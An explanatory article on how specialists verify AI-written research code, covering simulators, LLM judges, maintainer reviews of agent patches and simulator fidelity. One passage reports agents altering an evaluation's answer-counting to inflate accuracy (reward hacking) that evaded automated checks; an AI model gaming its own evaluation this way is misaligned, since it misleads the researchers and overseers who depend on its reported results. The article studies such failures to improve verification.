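# Human verification of AI-generated research code: what specialists check that automated and simulation-based evaluation misses

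## How AI agents write research code and how it is scored

Research code is code written to produce, test or support a research finding, such as a simulation, an experiment or a data analysis. AI systems increasingly write it. A research agent is a large language model placed in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run it, read the results and continue. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, requires that the system, not a person, choose the next action within at least one stage of the research. Another program, called an automated evaluator, usually grades the output. Human verification is the checking that people with knowledge of the field do in addition to that grading, or in place of it.

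### From a question to a write-up

Suppose a company runs a language model on four servers. Requests arrive in bursts, and a program called a router sends each one to a server, normally the one with the shortest queue. A researcher asks an agent to find a routing rule that reduces the average time a request takes to finish.

The agent reads the router's code and proposes to measure where requests lose time, try several alternative rules, and compare each with the existing rule on the same hour of recorded traffic. It then writes the new rule as a short function and runs it in a simulator rather than on the live servers. The simulator is a software model of the cluster that replays the recorded requests and computes when each would have finished. The score is the average completion time. The agent reads the score, changes the function and runs it again, perhaps a hundred times. Finally, it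 writes a report claiming that the new rule cuts completion time by, say, 30%.

In *Glia*, Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave almost the same task to real agents built on OpenAI's o3 model, with a simulated cluster of four GPUs (the chips that run language models). The agents cut the mean completion time from 40 seconds to under 23, using 20 simulations and less than two hours. A human expert had needed more than two weeks and over 100 simulations to reach similar insights.

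Other systems produce complete papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments, writes up the results and passes the manuscript to an automated reviewer. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor from Sakana AI, which assigns planning and coding to different agents. The planning agent has read-only access and records a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and the criteria the code must meet. The coding agent then writes and runs code based on that record. A person can later compare the code with the record to see whether it does what was intended.

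### How the score steers the search

In the simplest loop, the agent proposes a change to the code, trains a model briefly, and keeps the change only if the metric improves. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch this way. The Sakana system adds a correctness check, and a new program replaces the current best one only if it passes the check and scores strictly higher. Evolutionary coding agents, which *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines, keep an archive of programs, and a search procedure selects which ones to give the language model to modify next.

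In all of these, the score determines which code gets written as well as grading the finished work, so an error in the score sends the search in the wrong direction.

Suppose the simulator in the invented task leaves out what happens when a server runs out of memory. This is a modeling limitation, which is anything a simulator leaves out, simplifies or computes wrongly. Rule A would take 30 seconds per request on the real cluster, and its simulated time is also 30 seconds. Rule B, which crowds requests onto servers until their memory is full, would take 36 seconds on the real cluster, but its simulated time is 27 seconds, so the loop discards A and keeps B. The agent's next fifty proposals are edits of B, and the ones that crowd the servers more score even better.

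When scores are arranged so that higher is better, a candidate program's score is $s = q + e$, where $q is the program's true quality and $e$ is the evaluator's error. A loop that keeps the highest $s$ selects for both high $q$ and high $e$. Random error contributes to this even if it averages out to zero, because the best-scoring of a hundred candidates probably has a positive error as well as a high $q$. Repeating each run with different random seeds reduces the random error, and Hamadanian and colleagues used ten seeds. Repetition doesn't correct for the missing memory limit, which distorts every run in the same way.

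An agent can also raise $e$ through reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure. Lange and colleagues observed this when they asked agents to improve the training procedure of a small mathematics model, scored by the model's accuracy on a set of problems. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed how the program counted answers. The original program graded one answer per problem, but the altered one could draw several and grade the most common, which raises accuracy without any improvement in training. The researchers had asked for a better training algorithm but had never told the agents to keep the evaluation fixed. Neither the evaluator nor the written criteria flagged the altered programs, which the researchers found later in a manual audit. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens,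 but they show that reward hacking can get past two layers of automatic checking.

### The automated evaluators

A unit test runs a small part of the code on an input for which the programmer knows the correct output, and checks that the code produces that output. For the router, a test might send in a thousand requests and check that each reaches exactly one server. A pass is strong evidence about the cases tested but no evidence about the rest. Tests can also be used inside the loop to select code. *ParEVO* (2026), a system that writes code to run on many processors at once, is designed to select code using compilers and stress tests rather than a language model's reading of the code.

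Researchers use simulators to evaluate how well a design performs. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, a study of AI-driven systems research, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) prefer simulators to the real system because its code is often too large for a language model to take in at once and a simulated run can be orders of magnitude faster. Speed matters because the search requires many runs. Their searches took as many as 400 iterations and cost tens of dollars at most.

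A third kind of evaluator compares the agent's output with published numbers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) defines computational reproducibility as the ability to obtain a study's findings again from its original data and code, and treats it as a minimum that an AI system should meet before it takes part in research. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set a harder task by giving the agent the data and a description of the methods but not the original code. A new routing rule has no published result to match, but the old rule may have one. An agent that cannot reproduce the old rule's published delay has probably set up the experiment wrongly.

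Grading an agent by whether its answer matches a reference number can go wrong, as it did on CORE-Bench Hard. In each of this benchmark's 45 tasks, the agent gets a paper's code and data, reruns the analysis and answers questions about the results. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the logs of strong agents and found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks that allowed a shortcut, such as reading a value already in the files. Some of the errors had counted against the agents. According to Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the organizers declared the benchmark solved after people had corrected several grades by hand. The flaws had been hard to see while agents were weak, because few got far enough to run into them. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6,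 scored 100%, so good agents can now mostly rerun published code.

Where no test or reference number exists, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades an output against a rubric or written instructions. For example, in the automated reviewer that Lange and colleagues used, five separate calls to OpenAI's o4-mini model each review the manuscript, and a sixth combines the reviews in the role of a conference's area chair. The output is an overall mark from 1 to 10. Over 70 research runs, these marks tended to rise with the performance that the agents had measured (rank correlation 0.44). However, the papers given to the judge reported those measurements, which weakens the correlation as evidence that the marks are reliable. A paper that reported an inflated score could earn a better mark for it.

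Ding and colleagues rank checks of this kind on an eight-step ladder. Checks rank higher if passing them comes closer to guaranteeing that the claim is true, and if they are harder for an agent to pass without being right. Proof checkers for mathematics are at the top, followed by executable tests, then simulators and physical instruments. Human experts come sixth, because an agent can mislead a person more easily than it can mislead a compiler. A language model's own judgment is at the bottom, and its use is marked as contested. The ranking is fair as a measure of how independent a check is, but it doesn't measure how much the check covers. An agent can't easily cheat on the cases in a test suite, but someone still has to decide which cases to include.

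### Two meanings of simulation

"Simulation-based evaluation" can mean simulating the system under study, as the model of the server cluster does, or simulating a person. In the second case, a language model, called a simulated user, plays the human who would give the agent instructions, correct it or review its work.

Simulated users are common in tests of agents. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for tool-using agents, a language model plays the user. It receives a goal and instructions to reveal information gradually, and it ends the conversation once the goal is met. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a user built this way cannot decide that it no longer wants what it asked for. Newer designs use data from real people. *TellOnce* (2026) tests its simulated user against corrections that five AI researchers made, and *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds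 its simulated user from recordings of programmers working with coding agents. From each recording, the system extracts what the programmer wanted, what they would accept as done, and what prompted each request. When a new agent attempts the same job, a language model compares each of the agent's turns with those criteria and writes the reply that the programmer might have given.

An LLM judge then determines what share of the user's goals the agent met, and the system multiplies this share by $(n_{\text{real}}+1)/(n_{\text{sim}}+1)$, where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of follow-up messages from the real and simulated users. An agent that meets 80% of the goals but needs seven follow-ups, when the real user sent three, scores 80 × 4/8 = 40. If the simulated user invented an unnecessary complaint, the extra message would lower the agent's score, much as a missing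 memory limit would raise the score of a bad routing rule.

An evaluation can contain both sorts of simulation. For example, a language model could play the researcher in the routing task while the agent's code runs on a simulated cluster. A success would then be credible only if the simulated cluster modeled memory correctly and the simulated researcher objected where a real one would, and each of these conditions needs separate evidence.

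### Three questions about the same code

Someone who wants to rely on the new routing rule needs to know whether the code does what the specification asks, whether the specification describes the real problem, and whether the result supports the claim. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The Glia experiment shows that code can meet its specification without solving the problem. Responses were slow because servers ran out of memory. A request takes up more memory as the model writes its answer, and the router has no way to determine in advance how long the answer will be. When a server ran out, it dropped its youngest request, which lost all its progress and had to restart. About 26% of requests restarted, and those took 48.1 seconds on average, against 37.4 for the others. The rule that worked held requests back until a server had memory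 to spare. People had initially assumed that the slow responses came from uneven load across the servers. On that assumption, a reasonable specification would have been to keep the queues equally long, and an agent could have written flawless code to do it. Unit tests written from that specification would not have revealed the memory problem, because they would have been based on the same mistaken assumption.

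A simulator can expose a wrong specification if it models the part of the system where the problem lies. The simulator here exposed one because it modeled memory and restarts. Using the simulator in the invented example, which left out memory, the agents would have found no problem.

The claim must be checked separately. When Hamadanian and colleagues moved their rule to four real GPUs, its slowdown (response time divided by what it would be on an idle system) was less than a quarter of the shortest-queue rule's under the same load. This is good evidence that the rule is faster for this kind of traffic on this kind of hardware, but it would not support the claim that the rule is faster for language-model servers in general. They report that it helps less where memory is plentiful and requests are short.

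### Where a person can step in

A person can intervene at the plan, during the run, at the final code and at the claim. Some systems build in pauses for this. *ResearchLoop* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a series of gates where a plan becomes ready to run, a run ready to analyze, or a draft ready to review.

Lange and colleagues intervened at all four points in a project on Error Diffusion, a way to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. At the planning stage, they chose the research direction, the baseline and the criteria for valid code, one of which forbade the agent to introduce backpropagation indirectly. During the work, they applied the best version to a new set of control tasks and added another constraint. They then checked that the code tested the intended hypotheses and that the tables and figures came from that code. Finally, they rewrote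 a claim that one method "significantly" exceeded another, because the results showed the two were comparable, and removed citations that did not support the text. The paper was accepted at the ALIFE 2026 conference. This is a single case described by the system's developers, and it cannot show which interventions mattered most.

More human intervention can make the results worse. In one scheduling problem, Cheng and colleagues found that their hints about grouping transactions into batches led the search to worse designs, and that an agent without the hints found a policy 30% faster.

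Of the 24 published systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 21 disclose at least one point where a person can contribute, though supplying the topic is enough to count. Twenty of the 24 release their code, but only nine release the random seeds or execution logs that would let an outsider reconstruct what the agent did during a run.

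## Stating what specialists check and tests leave out

To check an agent's code, a person needs specialist criteria, the standards that researchers in a field use to decide whether code and results are sound and useful. Most researchers apply these from memory as they read, but writing them down before looking at a score is safer because a good score makes gaps easy to forgive. For example, a missing comparison looks like a detail to tidy up later when a specialist has already seen a 30% improvement in completion time. If the written criteria require that comparison, the specialist can't accept the claim until it has been made.

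For the routing rule, a systems specialist might write down four requirements: every request finishes exactly once; the old rule gets the same hardware, traffic and tuning effort as the new one; the slowest requests don't get slower; and the simulator models memory. The agent searched only for a better average completion time, which doesn't guarantee any of these.

### How to write a criterion

More than 20 software maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a shared project, have done this in detail for a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how each maintainer set tasks from their own project and listed what a patch (a proposed change to the code) would need before they accepted it. They marked each criterion as a blocker, which would stop them from accepting the patch, or a non-blocker,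 such as a style preference. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. For the router, losing requests would be a blocker, and an unclear variable name would be a non-blocker.

The maintainers then chose a way to check each criterion. Tests check behavior, a command checks that the project still builds, and an LLM judge checks readability. To check the tests the agent writes, the system runs them on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes both before and after a repair gives no evidence that the repair worked.

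Finally, the maintainers tested their own criteria by writing a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it would pass, and a valid but unconventional one to see whether it would fail.

One of the resulting blockers concerned a new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. If someone later redirected the function's output, only the first line of each long warning would be redirected. A test of the program's current behavior can't detect this problem, because the program still prints the right text in the right place.

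The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which is more time than most research projects have, but a usable list of criteria takes much less. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, maintainers commented on competing patches without knowing which was which, then edited and approved a list, which took 30 minutes to an hour per task. Language models, working separately, produced lists that covered 90.9% of the 242 approved criteria. A researcher could therefore have a model draft the list and spend the time on what is missing, although criteria for documentation are probably easier to guess than criteria for a plasma simulation. Only one maintainer set the criteria for each project, and the maintainers' priorities differed, so a second specialist might have written a different list.

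People most easily forget to write down the criteria that seem too obvious to mention. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a later version of the benchmark, gives more weight to thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score on this version in October 2026, at 45.5%.

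A list written in advance will still be incomplete. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people who added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output and reinterpreted the criteria they already had, a pattern known as criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among domain experts, and leaves open whether the experts were discovering what mattered or adapting to what the model had produced. A reasonable compromise is to draft the list, try it on output from an earlier task, revise it, and finalize it before looking at the new score. If a specialist adds a criterion after that, the list should record when and why.

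### Criteria in four fields

The table gives two typical criteria for each of four fields. Whether a result is worth publishing depends on further criteria, such as novelty.

| Field | Typical criterion | What a test sees | What only a reader of the code sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical physics | Units agree throughout | The result for a reference case matches the known value | A cutoff still in the old units, in a branch that the reference case never reaches |
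| Numerical physics | Energy, mass or flux is conserved | The totals before and after agree within a tolerance | A line that rescales the total at the end and so hides a loss |
| Computer systems | The new design is faster under realistic load | The output is correct, and the run is faster on the test workload | A workload so small that it never fills the memory |
| Computer systems | The comparison is fair | Both designs run and report a time | An old design left on default settings while the new one was tuned |
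| Machine learning | No information from the test data reaches training | The two sets share no identical examples | Scaling factors computed from all the data before the split |
| Machine learning | The model ignores padding and reads the data | Array sizes are right and the training error falls | A reversed mask, which hides the data and keeps the padding |
| Quantitative social science | The sample represents the population in the claim | The number of rows matches the expected number | A filter that drops everyone who did not report an income |
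| Quantitative social science | The stated uncertainty fits how the data were collected | The regression runs and the coefficient matches a reference | Pupils in the same class treated as independent observations |

The entries on units, conservation and masks are based on real defects that *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected from scientific software. The social-science entries follow ordinary practice in that field. The last column depends on which tests exist, since anyone can write a test for a reversed mask once a reader has noticed it. Even then, someone who knows the field has to approve the tolerance, which is how far a total may drift before the test fails.

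In computer systems, reading the code isn't always enough either. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) points out that patches that pass the same tests can differ in speed, and that a benchmark scored on correctness cannot detect the difference. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for performance problems and found that, of 30 that maintainers had accepted, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on the main workload. Only about one fix in nine included a test of the performance property, and about a third of the performance tests and benchmarks used a toy workload. A specialist who cares about speed has to ask for a measurement and check what workload it used.

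### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with human review of general software. For its August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed those developers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 points). METR's staff then checked 15 of the solutions, each for a different task, for five kinds of failure and judged that none was ready to merge as it stood.

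| Failure | Among the 11 solutions that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for major components | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Except for failures in core functionality, the problems appeared about as often in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. In one task, the agent wrote a function that cuts up a string without splitting an emoji. It passed the tests and did the same job as the human version, but it duplicated something the project already had, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix it in 15 minutes. The average estimate for the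 four solutions that passed was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

Four solutions are too few to give a reliable rate, and they had been judged by METR's own staff rather than the projects' maintainers. In March 2026 METR published a larger study that addressed both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects, where a patch counts as a solution if it passes the tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review 296 AI-written patches. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

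The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR mixed in human patches that the projects had already merged (accepted into their code), and didn't tell the maintainers who had written which. This blinding matters because people judge code differently when they know that AI wrote it. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganize code without altering its behavior, 146 people rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. METR's blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer could have remembered an old human patch or recognized the style of AI code. The maintainers also saw the same problem several times,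 solved by different models, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

After a correction for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the patches' test pass rate (standard error 2.7). At the corrected rate, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 did little better than 3.7 Sonnet on final acceptance, though more of its rejected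 patches failed only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Patches that pass the tests without solving the problem are the worrying ones for researchers, because their output can be wrong with nothing to indicate it.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer as a reviewer, so there is no way to tell whether pytest has stricter standards or had a stricter reviewer.

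### The correction for reviewer noise

Maintainers sometimes reject good code. To find out how often, METR asked them to review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted about 68%. They rated around 85% of these patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over details.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rate would be

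$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%.$$

The maintainers accepted the model's patches half as often as they accepted human patches that had already been merged. The test scores stay the same because every human patch passes the tests.

Without the correction, the average gap is 34.9 points instead of 24.2. If $A$ is the average test pass rate and $M$ is the average uncorrected acceptance rate, then $A - M = 34.9$ and $A - M/0.68 = 24.2$, so $A \approx 58\%$ and $M \approx 23\%$. The correction raises the acceptance rate to about 33%. The uncorrected gap is the better guide to how often these four people would have accepted a patch that passes the benchmark. The corrected gap is fairer to the models, because it adjusts for the sort of objection that maintainers also raise to good human work.

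Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 55% to 81%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its error bars. Over that range, the corrected gap would be about 16 to 30 points, so there is clearly a gap, but its size is quite uncertain.

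METR's cautions are mostly about how to interpret the gap. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it suspects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers had to work without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model tested was from late 2025.

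There is only weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers is improving more slowly than test scores. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but it fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release.

Tests can also reject correct work, so METR may have counted some patches as failures that a maintainer would have accepted, which could make its gap too large. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it checked this on a small sample, it found wrongly rejected patches for only one problem out of 27. However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it reviewed. At least six engineers examined each problem. In one case, the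 tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. The 138 problems were unusually hard ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

Later models show a similar gap on a benchmark that scores quality separately. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for each model on the same tasks. On the basic score, GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% and Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. When the score also covered design preferences, GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9% and Fable 5 to 29.1%, which reversed their order. The second score is weaker evidence than METR's human reviews because it relies partly on a model acting as a "taste judge", but the change suggests that someone who picks an agent by its test results alone may pick the wrong one.

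### From general software to research code

METR's maintainers were judging general-purpose software, so applying their results to research code is an inference. The gap could be smaller for research code, because many research scripts serve one paper and never become part of a larger project, so a breach of house style matters less. It could also be larger, because a new simulation may have only a few tests that the agent wrote itself, while a mature library has tests accumulated over years.

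*SWE-bench Science* offers more direct evidence. An earlier benchmark, *AInsteinBench* (2025), took 244 problems from six scientific projects and scored agents on the projects' tests. For *SWE-bench Science*, Xu and colleagues took 119 problems from 98 projects in 20 scientific fields and wrote two sets of tests. The agent could use the public tests while it worked, but the private tests stayed hidden until it had finished. The private tests changed things like the scale of the problem, the order of the coordinates or the boundary conditions, so a repair that only fit the visible example would fail them.

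The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, averaged 96.6% on the public tests and 75.1% on the private tests, a drop of about 21 points. It fully solved only 47.9% of the tasks. This figure is lower than the private test average because a task counts as solved only if every private test passes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed all the public tests and solved 42.0% of the tasks.

Xu and colleagues sorted Opus 5's 58 scientific failures by cause. Twenty-four came from a wrong or incomplete scientific concept. In another 21, the agent repaired one part of the program but not the parts that depended on it. In 11, the repair worked for the case at hand but not for others governed by the same principle. In the remaining two, the agent treated only the symptom.

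One task shows how a scientific mistake can look like reasonable code. A program projects a map of numbered brain regions onto the surface of the brain. Averaging neighboring values is a normal way to project a measurement such as temperature, but averaging region numbers 3 and 5 gives 4, which may be a different part of the brain. A test that checks for valid region numbers would still pass, because the output contains only those.

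The private tests are still automated tests, so specialists can turn at least some of their criteria into code. But someone had to know that region numbers can't be averaged before writing a test for it. The benchmark also doesn't measure what a specialist would object to in a solution that passes every test. Its coverage is uneven, with 24 tasks in chemistry, one in statistics and none in social science.

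A specialist who gives an agent criteria in advance still has to check the finished code against them. Xu and colleagues ran two models on 91 tasks, with and without specialist material such as scientific explanations, excerpts from papers and expert guidance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 tasks with the material and 15 without it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without it. These differences are small and could be chance, but in some of the GPT-5.6 Sol cases the agent appeared to settle too early on an explanation it had been given.

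## Testing the simulator before trusting its scores

One of the specialist's four requirements for the routing rule was that the simulator model memory. The other three concern the rule and its comparison with the old one. The rule's code doesn't show whether the simulator models memory, so someone has to examine the simulator separately. This matters a great deal in research on computer systems, where researchers often use the simulator's scores to choose which of several hundred designs to look at.

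### Letting simulator scores select designs

Cheng and colleagues describe "AI-driven research for systems", a search in which a language model proposes designs and an evaluator, usually a simulator, scores them. The researcher supplies a problem description, a starting program and a set of workloads, which are records of the work the system must do. The researcher's effort shifts to choosing the problem and building the evaluator.

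They think performance problems suit this approach for four reasons. Anyone can find out whether a design is faster by running it. Correctness is usually easy to check, for example by confirming that a load balancer assigns every task. The code that changes is short, often just the core of a scheduler, so a person can read it and understand the idea. Simulated runs also use few resources, so a search is practical even if most of its runs are wasted. Over a third of the papers at five leading systems and database conferences have a performance algorithm as their main contribution, so the approach could apply to a large part of the field.

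The results so far are good. In a longer follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three search programs on ten problems. One problem was to spread the work of a large language model's specialized parts evenly across chips. A search found a method that balanced the load as well as the best known method and ran 13 times faster. For congestion control in a data center network, the best design cut queues by 49% at similar throughput. For moving data cheaply between clouds, the searches found nothing better than the published method. Each search took eight hours or less and cost at most $30.

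The argument about speed is the weakest of the four, because running a design in a simulator shows only how fast it is in the simulator. For example, the simulator Cheng and colleagues used for scheduling database transactions counts every operation as one unit of time. In a real database, some operations take much longer than others, so a schedule that is shorter in the simulator might not finish sooner.

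### What an evaluator needs

Cheng and colleagues accept that such a search is only as good as its evaluator, and they describe what a good evaluator needs.

Fidelity means that the evaluator reproduces the behavior that matters for the problem. A simulator for CPU scheduling, for example, can leave out most of the operating system. How much detail is enough also depends on the designs that the search might try. A simulator without a memory limit could be accurate for every routing rule a company has used, because none of them fills the memory, but wrong once an agent proposes one that does. Agreement with the real system on old designs is therefore weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate for new ones.

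Generality means that the workloads vary enough that a design can't succeed by suiting just one. When the researchers scored a scheduler on a single pattern of machine availability, the search produced a policy that did worse on other patterns. Human designs have the same weakness. The human expert in the Glia study, a systems researcher with over 20 years of experience, designed a router for the four-GPU workload. Hamadanian and colleagues later simulated that router with a larger model, eight GPUs and prompts about 70 times as long as the answers. The router kept the wait for the first word of an answer within the required limit only up to 1.5 requests a second, and the wait was longer than with simple rules such as sending requests to each server in turn. A router that Glia designed for the new conditions stayed within the limit up to 7 requests a second. The comparison is unfair to the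 expert, who had designed for a different workload, but it shows that a good score on one workload is little evidence that a design will do well on another.

Evaluations also have to be fast and repeatable, because a search needs hundreds of them, and adding detail slows them down. Cheng and colleagues suggest a cascade of evaluators that starts with a rough cost model, moves through increasingly detailed simulators, and ends with the real system. For example, a rough formula might score 1,000 designs in a second each, a detailed simulator might score the best 50 in ten minutes each, and the real cluster might test the best three in a day.

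A cascade can't recover a good design that the rough evaluator rejects, although it does catch a bad one that the rough evaluator overrates. A good design could easily have been lost this way in the Glia study. The first version of the rule that keeps some memory free almost eliminated restarts, but it raised the average completion time from 40 seconds to over 50, so a filter on completion time would have rejected it. The agents had measured restarts as well as the score, so they kept the idea, tuned its two settings and combined it with a policy of sending short prompts first, which produced the successful final rule. Sending a few rejected designs on to the precise stage would show how often the rough stage is wrong.

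### When a modeling limitation changes the choice

Every simulator leaves something out. This often does no harm, but it can reverse the ranking of two designs if the omission affects one more than the other. Suppose a request really takes 120 ms under design A and 110 ms under design B. If the simulator omits 20 ms of network delay from both, it gives 100 ms for A and 90 ms for B, so B still looks faster. If it omits 30 ms from A and 5 ms from B, it gives 90 ms for A and 105 ms for B, so A looks faster.

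Write $T_A$ and $T_B$ for the true times and $m_A$ and $m_B$ for the omitted parts. The simulated gap between the designs is

$$(T_A - m_A) - (T_B - m_B) = (T_A - T_B) - (m_A - m_B).$$

An omission that is the same for both designs doesn't change their ranking. The true gap here is 10 ms, so the ranking flips once the simulator omits over 10 ms more from A than from B. The omissions total 35 ms in the case where A wrongly comes out ahead and 40 ms in the case where B stays ahead. A simulator can therefore have a smaller average error and still rank the worse design first.

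In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) constructed realistic cases of both kinds for language-model servers. A server answers a request by reading the prompt and then writing the answer. One server can do both, or it can send its stored record of the prompt over the network to another server, which writes the answer. In the system they specified, all transfers leaving a GPU share one network connection. They altered the simulator so that every pair of GPUs has its own connection and simultaneous transfers don't queue. This change makes a design that sends transfers to many different GPUs at once look better than it is, but doesn't affect a design that never transfers anything.

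| Workload | Design | Response time, altered simulator | Response time, correct sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transfers | Stay on the same server | 3.465 s | 3.465 s |
| Smaller transfers | Move to the least busy server | 2.826 s | 3.030 s |
| Larger transfers | Stay on the same server | 1.816 s | 1.816 s |
| Larger transfers | Move to the least busy server | 1.649 s | 2.056 s |

The times are 95th percentiles, so 95% of requests finish sooner. With the smaller transfers, moving is 0.64 seconds faster than staying in the altered simulator. Modeling sharing correctly adds 0.20 seconds to moving's time, so moving is still better. When the transfers are about twice as large, moving is 0.17 seconds faster, but correct sharing adds 0.41 seconds, so staying is better. The simulator has the same limitation in both cases, but it changes which choice is better only when the error it causes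 is larger than the lead. A researcher can often estimate that error with a few lines of arithmetic, without building a better simulator.

A simulator can make large errors and still pick the best design. In another of their cases, on choosing which server should receive a request, the altered simulator overstated the best design's response time by 49% but still ranked it first.

### Whether language models can judge a simulator

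Some research agents read the simulator's results and decide which designs to keep, so it would help if they could tell the simulator's harmless limitations from its harmful ones. Hwang and colleagues tested whether agents can do this in November 2026. They started with a reference simulator of language-model serving and made seven altered versions, each with one computation changed. One version estimates the work in a processing step from its largest request instead of adding up all the requests.

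For each alteration, they found pairs of workloads on which the altered simulator ranks the same design first. On one workload of each pair, the reference simulator also ranks that design first, and the researchers call the problem *upheld*. On the other, the reference simulator ranks a different design first, and the problem is *overturned*. The 29 pairs gave 58 problems. Thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models attempted each problem three times, choosing among four designs. The models could read a correct description of the system along with the altered simulator's code, settings and outputs, but nobody told them that anything was wrong.

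If $U$ is the percentage of upheld problems that a model gets right and $O$ is the percentage of overturned ones, then

$$J = \frac{U+O}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{U-O}{2}.$$

$J$ measures the model's judgment, and $D$ measures how much it leans toward the simulator's choice. $D$ is positive when the model does better on problems where the simulator's choice is right. A program that always accepted the simulator's choice would have $U = 100$ and $O = 0$, so $J$ and $D$ would both be 50.

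Adding the two formulas gives $U = J + D$, and subtracting them gives $O = J - D$. GPT-6 Sol had $J = 66$ and $D = +29$, so $U = 95$ and $O = 37$. Grok 4.7 had almost the same judgment, $J = 67$, but $D = +10$, so $U = 77$ and $O = 57$. As a checker, GPT-6 Sol would rarely reject a good design but would miss nearly two thirds of the wrong choices. Grok 4.7 would miss fewer than half of the wrong choices but reject almost a quarter of the good designs. The exact figures, in the table below, sometimes differ by a point because $J$ and $D$ are rounded here.

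| Model | Upheld, % | Overturned, % | J | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83 | 22 | 52 | +30 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 51 | +49 |
| Always accept the simulator's choice | 100 | 0 | 50 | +50 |

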